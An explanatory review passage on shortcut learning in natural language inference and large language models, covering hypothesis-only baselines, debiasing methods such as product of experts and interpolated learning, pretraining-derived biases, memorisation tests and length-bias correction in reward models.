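A high hypothesis-only score does not prove that a full model ignores the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* tested this on 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had solved. One author rewrote each premise to change the label, and another checked the result. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI labelled 76–90% of the rewritten pairs correctly for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. It averaged about 73%, compared with 91% on the normal test set.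 The model clearly used the premise, but less reliably than the paper's title suggests.

Partial-input tests are still used well beyond NLI. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It tests whether a judge follows a cue by moving the cue elsewhere in the same run and leaving the error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be the reason.

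## Do large language models take the same shortcuts, and do the same remedies help?

Developers can fine-tune a large language model on an NLI dataset such as MNLI, as earlier researchers did with BERT, or prompt it with a description of the task and perhaps a few examples. Debiased focal loss (DFL), product of experts (PoE) and confidence regularisation apply directly to fine-tuning, because they only change the training loss. Prompting has no training loss and does not change the model's parameters, so these methods cannot be used, and any shortcut the model takes comes from its earlier training.

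### Large models fine-tuned on NLI data

Developers often fine-tune models on text that other models wrote, which can contain stronger artefacts than crowd workers' writing. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested whether fine-tuning on such text strengthens the overlap shortcut. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, to write new sentence pairs in the style of MNLI. They trained other copies as classifiers, first on 0 to 391,722 real MNLI pairs and then on up to 73,080 more, either synthetic or real.

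Zhang and Pavlick expected the synthetic pairs to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS, the challenge set for the overlap shortcut. This clearly happened only with the classifier that had started with 20,000 real pairs. In most settings, adding real data led to higher HANS accuracy than adding synthetic data, but the difference was smaller than they had expected. A possible reason is that pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis were labelled entailment almost as often in MNLI (90%) as in the synthetic data (92%), though such pairs made up 0.6% of MNLI and 1.5% of the synthetic data.

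A further test used synthetic data selected so that every entailment pair had full lexical overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailment cases with lexical overlap then fell towards zero. This shows that a model much larger than BERT can still learn the shortcut when the data contains no counterexamples. The test did not include any debiasing method.

Korakakis and colleagues did compare a new method, interpolated learning, with the older ones. A small model, TinyBERT, first divides the training set into examples it gets right and examples it gets wrong. Whenever the main model trains on an example $x_i$ from the first group, the method picks a random example $x_j$ with the same label from the second group and mixes their internal representations:

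$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j).$$

Here $f$ is the main model's encoder and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. For example, an entailment with high word overlap may take on some features of an entailment with low overlap. Overlap then becomes a weaker signal, but the example keeps its label and its full weight. The table shows accuracy for BERT-base, averaged over five runs.

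| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 55.9 |
| PoE | 83.8 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 61.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 71.9 | 87.1 | 62.4 |
| Interpolated learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 87.8 | 68.7 |

Interpolated learning scored 3.7 points higher than confidence regularisation on HANS and 6.3 points higher on FEVER-Symmetric, with similar accuracy on ordinary data. It also did not make word overlap easier to read out of the model's representations. Compression, which measures how easily word overlap can be read out, was 2.7 for interpolated learning, 2.9 for ordinary training, 3.9 for PoE and 4.5 for confidence regularisation.

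Much of the gain may come from the mixing itself. Mixup, an older method that blends random pairs of examples, reached 69.3% on HANS, about half of the improvement. The choice of helper also made little difference. HANS accuracy was 74.8% even when BERT-large, which should be capable of a good deal of real inference, divided the examples.

Korakakis and colleagues compared interpolated learning with PoE and confidence regularisation only on BERT-base. On eight larger models, they compared it only with ordinary training, and the gains on HANS were 4.4 to 6.6 points, smaller than the 13.2 points on BERT-base. The largest model, T5-3B with three billion parameters, rose from 78.9% to 84.5%. Larger models already score higher with ordinary training, so they have less room to improve.

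### Compressing what fine-tuning changed

A developer can also try to remove the shortcut after fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, take the difference between each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning and split it into simple components, ordered by size:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

This is the singular value decomposition, where $\sigma_i$ is the size of component $i$ and the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its direction. The method keeps only the largest components and adds them back to the original weights. It is based on the hypothesis that the large components contain what the model learned about the task, while the small ones contain more of the shortcut.

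The experiments tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B on MNLI, FEVER, the paraphrase dataset QQP and the toxicity dataset CivilComments. For each model and dataset, they measured the gap in accuracy between examples that follow the shortcut and examples that contradict it. Keeping 5–20% of the components reduced this gap by between 23% (Gemma on MNLI) and 68%, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The paper's summary reports a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.

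Keeping the smallest components or a random selection worked worse, so the choice of components matters. But discarding most of an update also moves the model back towards its original state, before it had learned the dataset's shortcuts. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the reduction on MNLI comes from this. They also say the method needs no group labels, yet the share of components they report is the one that gave the best result on an evaluation set with group labels. Without such labels, a developer would not know what share to keep. The paper does not compare the method with PoE, DFL or confidence regularisation.

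### Shortcuts from pretraining

Prompted models can have shortcuts that do not come from an NLI dataset. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, each prompted with four worked examples. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, without showing it a premise. They then paired the hypothesis with a random premise about the same people or things. For example, they paired the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas" with the premise "George Bush resided in Texas".

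Such premises rarely entail the hypothesis, although a manual check found that about 10% did. The models were still 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" when they had already judged the hypothesis true. This resembles the hypothesis-only shortcut, except that it relies on remembered facts instead of telltale wording. LLaMA and PaLM had received no training beyond pretraining, so the bias must have come from pretraining.

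McKenna and colleagues found a second shortcut when they replaced names with placeholders such as "location X". The models were then 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. This shortcut often works because rare words tend to be more specific than common ones, and a specific word can entail a more general one, as "sprint" entails "run".

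These shortcuts had a large effect on performance. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where its belief about the hypothesis pointed to the right answer and 10.8 on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. When placeholders replaced the names, the scores were 67.1 and 18.8.

### Several weak cues at once

By 2025, prompted models did much better on HANS than ordinary BERT. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) report that, with no examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B scored 76.2%, Gemma3-27B 73.7% and Llama3.1-8B 65.5%. Adding three MNLI examples raised the scores to 79.8%, 76.5% and 69.9%.

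Sun and colleagues suspected that cues which do little harm separately might mislead a model together. They used GPT-5.1, in its version of 13 November 2025, to check which known cues still had an effect. On 3,000 MNLI pairs with very similar sentences and equally common labels, it answered "entailment" 40.7% of the time instead of 33.3%. They then generated 6,000 pairs from templates, each with five cues that favour "entailment":

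- The hypothesis is much shorter than the premise.
- It shares most of its words with the premise.
- The two sentences are similar in meaning.
- One of them contains a word such as "might".
- The premise names a mostly male occupation and the hypothesis says "he".

Each pair in a second set has three of the five cues. "Reasoning" in the table means the model worked through the problem before answering.

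| Model | Three cues | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only a little, but GPT-5.1 gained 17 points on the three-cue set. All four developers have since released newer models, so these scores do not show what current models can do.

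Ambiguous pronouns may also offer a simpler explanation for the low scores on five cues. A third of the pairs are neutral only because the premise never gives the person's gender. If Alex is a constable who did something, "He might have done it" counts as neutral because Alex could be a woman. Many readers would assume "he" refers to Alex and answer "entailment". A model that did so every time and got everything else right would score 67%. The models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailments, which this ambiguity does not explain, so the cues probably have some effect.

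Debiasing a prompted model means changing its prompt, its output scores or its internal components. Batch calibration, for example, estimates the model's general preference for each label from a batch of inputs and corrects for it, which is a little like dividing by the prediction of a bias-only model that sees none of the sentence pair. Across four such methods, the best result for Qwen3-235B with no examples in its prompt was a gain of 2.0 points on HANS and 1.6 on the five-cue set. Adding three MNLI examples to the prompt gained 3.6 and 3.7 points.

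### Adding the meaning to the prompt

A model that confuses "The doctor paid the actor" with "The actor paid the doctor" should benefit from an explicit description of who did what. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested this with Abstract Meaning Representation, which describes a sentence as a graph of events and participants. Adding the graphs to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS from 82% to 87% but lowered it on MNLI from 91% to 75%.

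The gain on HANS came from GPT-4o answering "not entailed" more often. This shift raises HANS accuracy, as it did for some debiased BERT models. Two sentences with the same meaning can have quite different graphs, and GPT-4o treated these differences as evidence against entailment. Fine-tuning BERT with the graphs did not help either. Its HANS accuracy was 52% with text alone and 47% or 49% with graphs added, depending on the format.

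### Shortcuts or memory?

A prompted model might do well on MNLI because it saw the dataset during pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, examined this in November 2026 with eight language models. They deleted all nouns from the sentence pairs, which often leaves too little for a person to judge, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model retained:

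$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{accuracy without nouns} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on the original} - \text{chance}}.$$

They compared MNLI with ANLI, whose annotators had tried to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. The table shows six of the eight models and a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

| Model | MNLI accuracy, original text | Retained on MNLI ($R$) | Retained on ANLI ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|
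| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 38 |

All the models that answered directly retained clearly more on MNLI than on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned first, retained almost as much on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 examples per task.

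Memorisation of pretraining data does not seem to explain the difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public pretraining corpus for the premises, then compared the examples whose premises they found with the rest. Of 80 comparisons across four open-weight models, seven showed a statistically significant difference, when about four would be expected by chance. These differences went in both directions.

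New examples gave stronger evidence, because none of the eight models tested could have memorised them. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for text published after 1 September 2026, following either MNLI's instructions or instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. After volunteers checked the labels, 168 examples in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues remained. When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples. When function words such as "not" were removed instead, the advantage shifted to the examples without the cues.

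The models can therefore use the telltale words that Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018, even without being fine-tuned on MNLI. This does not show that they rely on these words when the sentence is complete, because a model that has to label a sentence without nouns can only guess from the words that are left.

### What would a bias-only model need in post-training?

After pretraining, developers train a language model to write whole answers. The methods in earlier sections need a bias-only probability for a correct label, but an open question has no fixed set of labels and often has many good answers. If the whole answer were treated as the label, DFL would leave its weight at almost exactly 1 even if a bias-only model gave each of 100 words a probability of 0.9, because the answer's probability would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

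Applying debiased focal loss word by word would down-weight the many words that are easy to predict because of grammar, along with any shortcut. The bias-only model would have to predict each word from the shortcut alone, and designers would have to specify that shortcut.

Preference data avoids both problems. People compare two responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. This is a task with two labels, and it has a well-known shortcut, which is that longer responses tend to win. If $r$ is the main model's score and $b$ the bias-only model's, a product of experts gives response A a probability of

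$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_A - r_B) + (b_A - b_B)]}}.$$

If the bias-only model scores the longer response 2 points higher and the main model is undecided, their product gives the longer response an 88% probability of being preferred. The gradient on the main model's score difference is then 0.12 if people preferred the longer response and 0.88 if they preferred the shorter one, compared with 0.50 in ordinary training.

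Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied PoE to reward models in *Loose lips sink ships*, using a main model with 7 billion parameters and a bias-only model with 560 million. To stop the small model from learning what makes a response good, they added random noise to its input, which obscures the words but leaves the length intact. They trained both models together, then used only the main one to train the assistant. The main model's rewards depended less on length than an ordinary reward model's, and they report that the assistant improved regardless of response length.

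However, the small model is not restricted to length, so it may also learn other easy signals, including legitimate ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a lightweight model specifically to fit the relation between length and reward. It fits this relation as a curve, whereas earlier methods often assumed a straight line. It reports improvements on several benchmarks, both when the reward model picked the best of several responses and when it labelled preference data for further training.

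Post-training data can contain shortcuts other than length. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) planted artefacts, such as an irrelevant date in correct answers, in 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good answers, with DPO and KTO, which also learn from rejected answers. DPO and KTO did better on mathematics, and supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about documents. Increasing the share of data with artefacts from 10% to 90% sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Since the methods already differed at 10%, their results may reflect which method suits which task more than resistance to shortcuts. None of the methods used a bias-only model.

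### Replacing the events with symbols

When a model's shortcut depends on the names used in a problem, a developer may be able to remove it by changing the text. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, did this for two reasoning benchmarks. In one of them, PrOntoQA, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules, a task similar to NLI. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the events in each problem and replace them with placeholders. A program then assigned random capital letters to the placeholders, so that no letter could become a cue. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the rewritten problems and rewrote the test problems in the same way.

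The table gives accuracy on PrOntoQA when the model learned to produce only the answer. The test problems had familiar events, events rearranged to contradict common sense, or meaningless names.

| Training | Familiar | Rearranged | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original text | 99.8 | 61.5 | 71.3 |
| 100 examples, symbols | 89.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| 90% of the data, original text | 100.0 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
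| 90% of the data, symbols | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

With the original text, more data did not improve accuracy on rearranged events. Using symbols instead raised it by 22 points with 100 examples and by 33 points with most of the data. Gui and Ji say that symbols reduce accuracy on familiar problems by at most 3%, but with 100 examples the drop was almost 11 points. The small model in this comparison also had help from GPT-4o-mini on every test problem.

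The method is simpler than a bias-only model because it needs no estimate of how strong the shortcut is. But it works only if renaming the events doesn't change the answer. This holds for formal logic, where the problem states every rule. In NLI, however, "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running" because of what the words mean, so replacing "dog" and "animal" with letters would remove the reason for the label.
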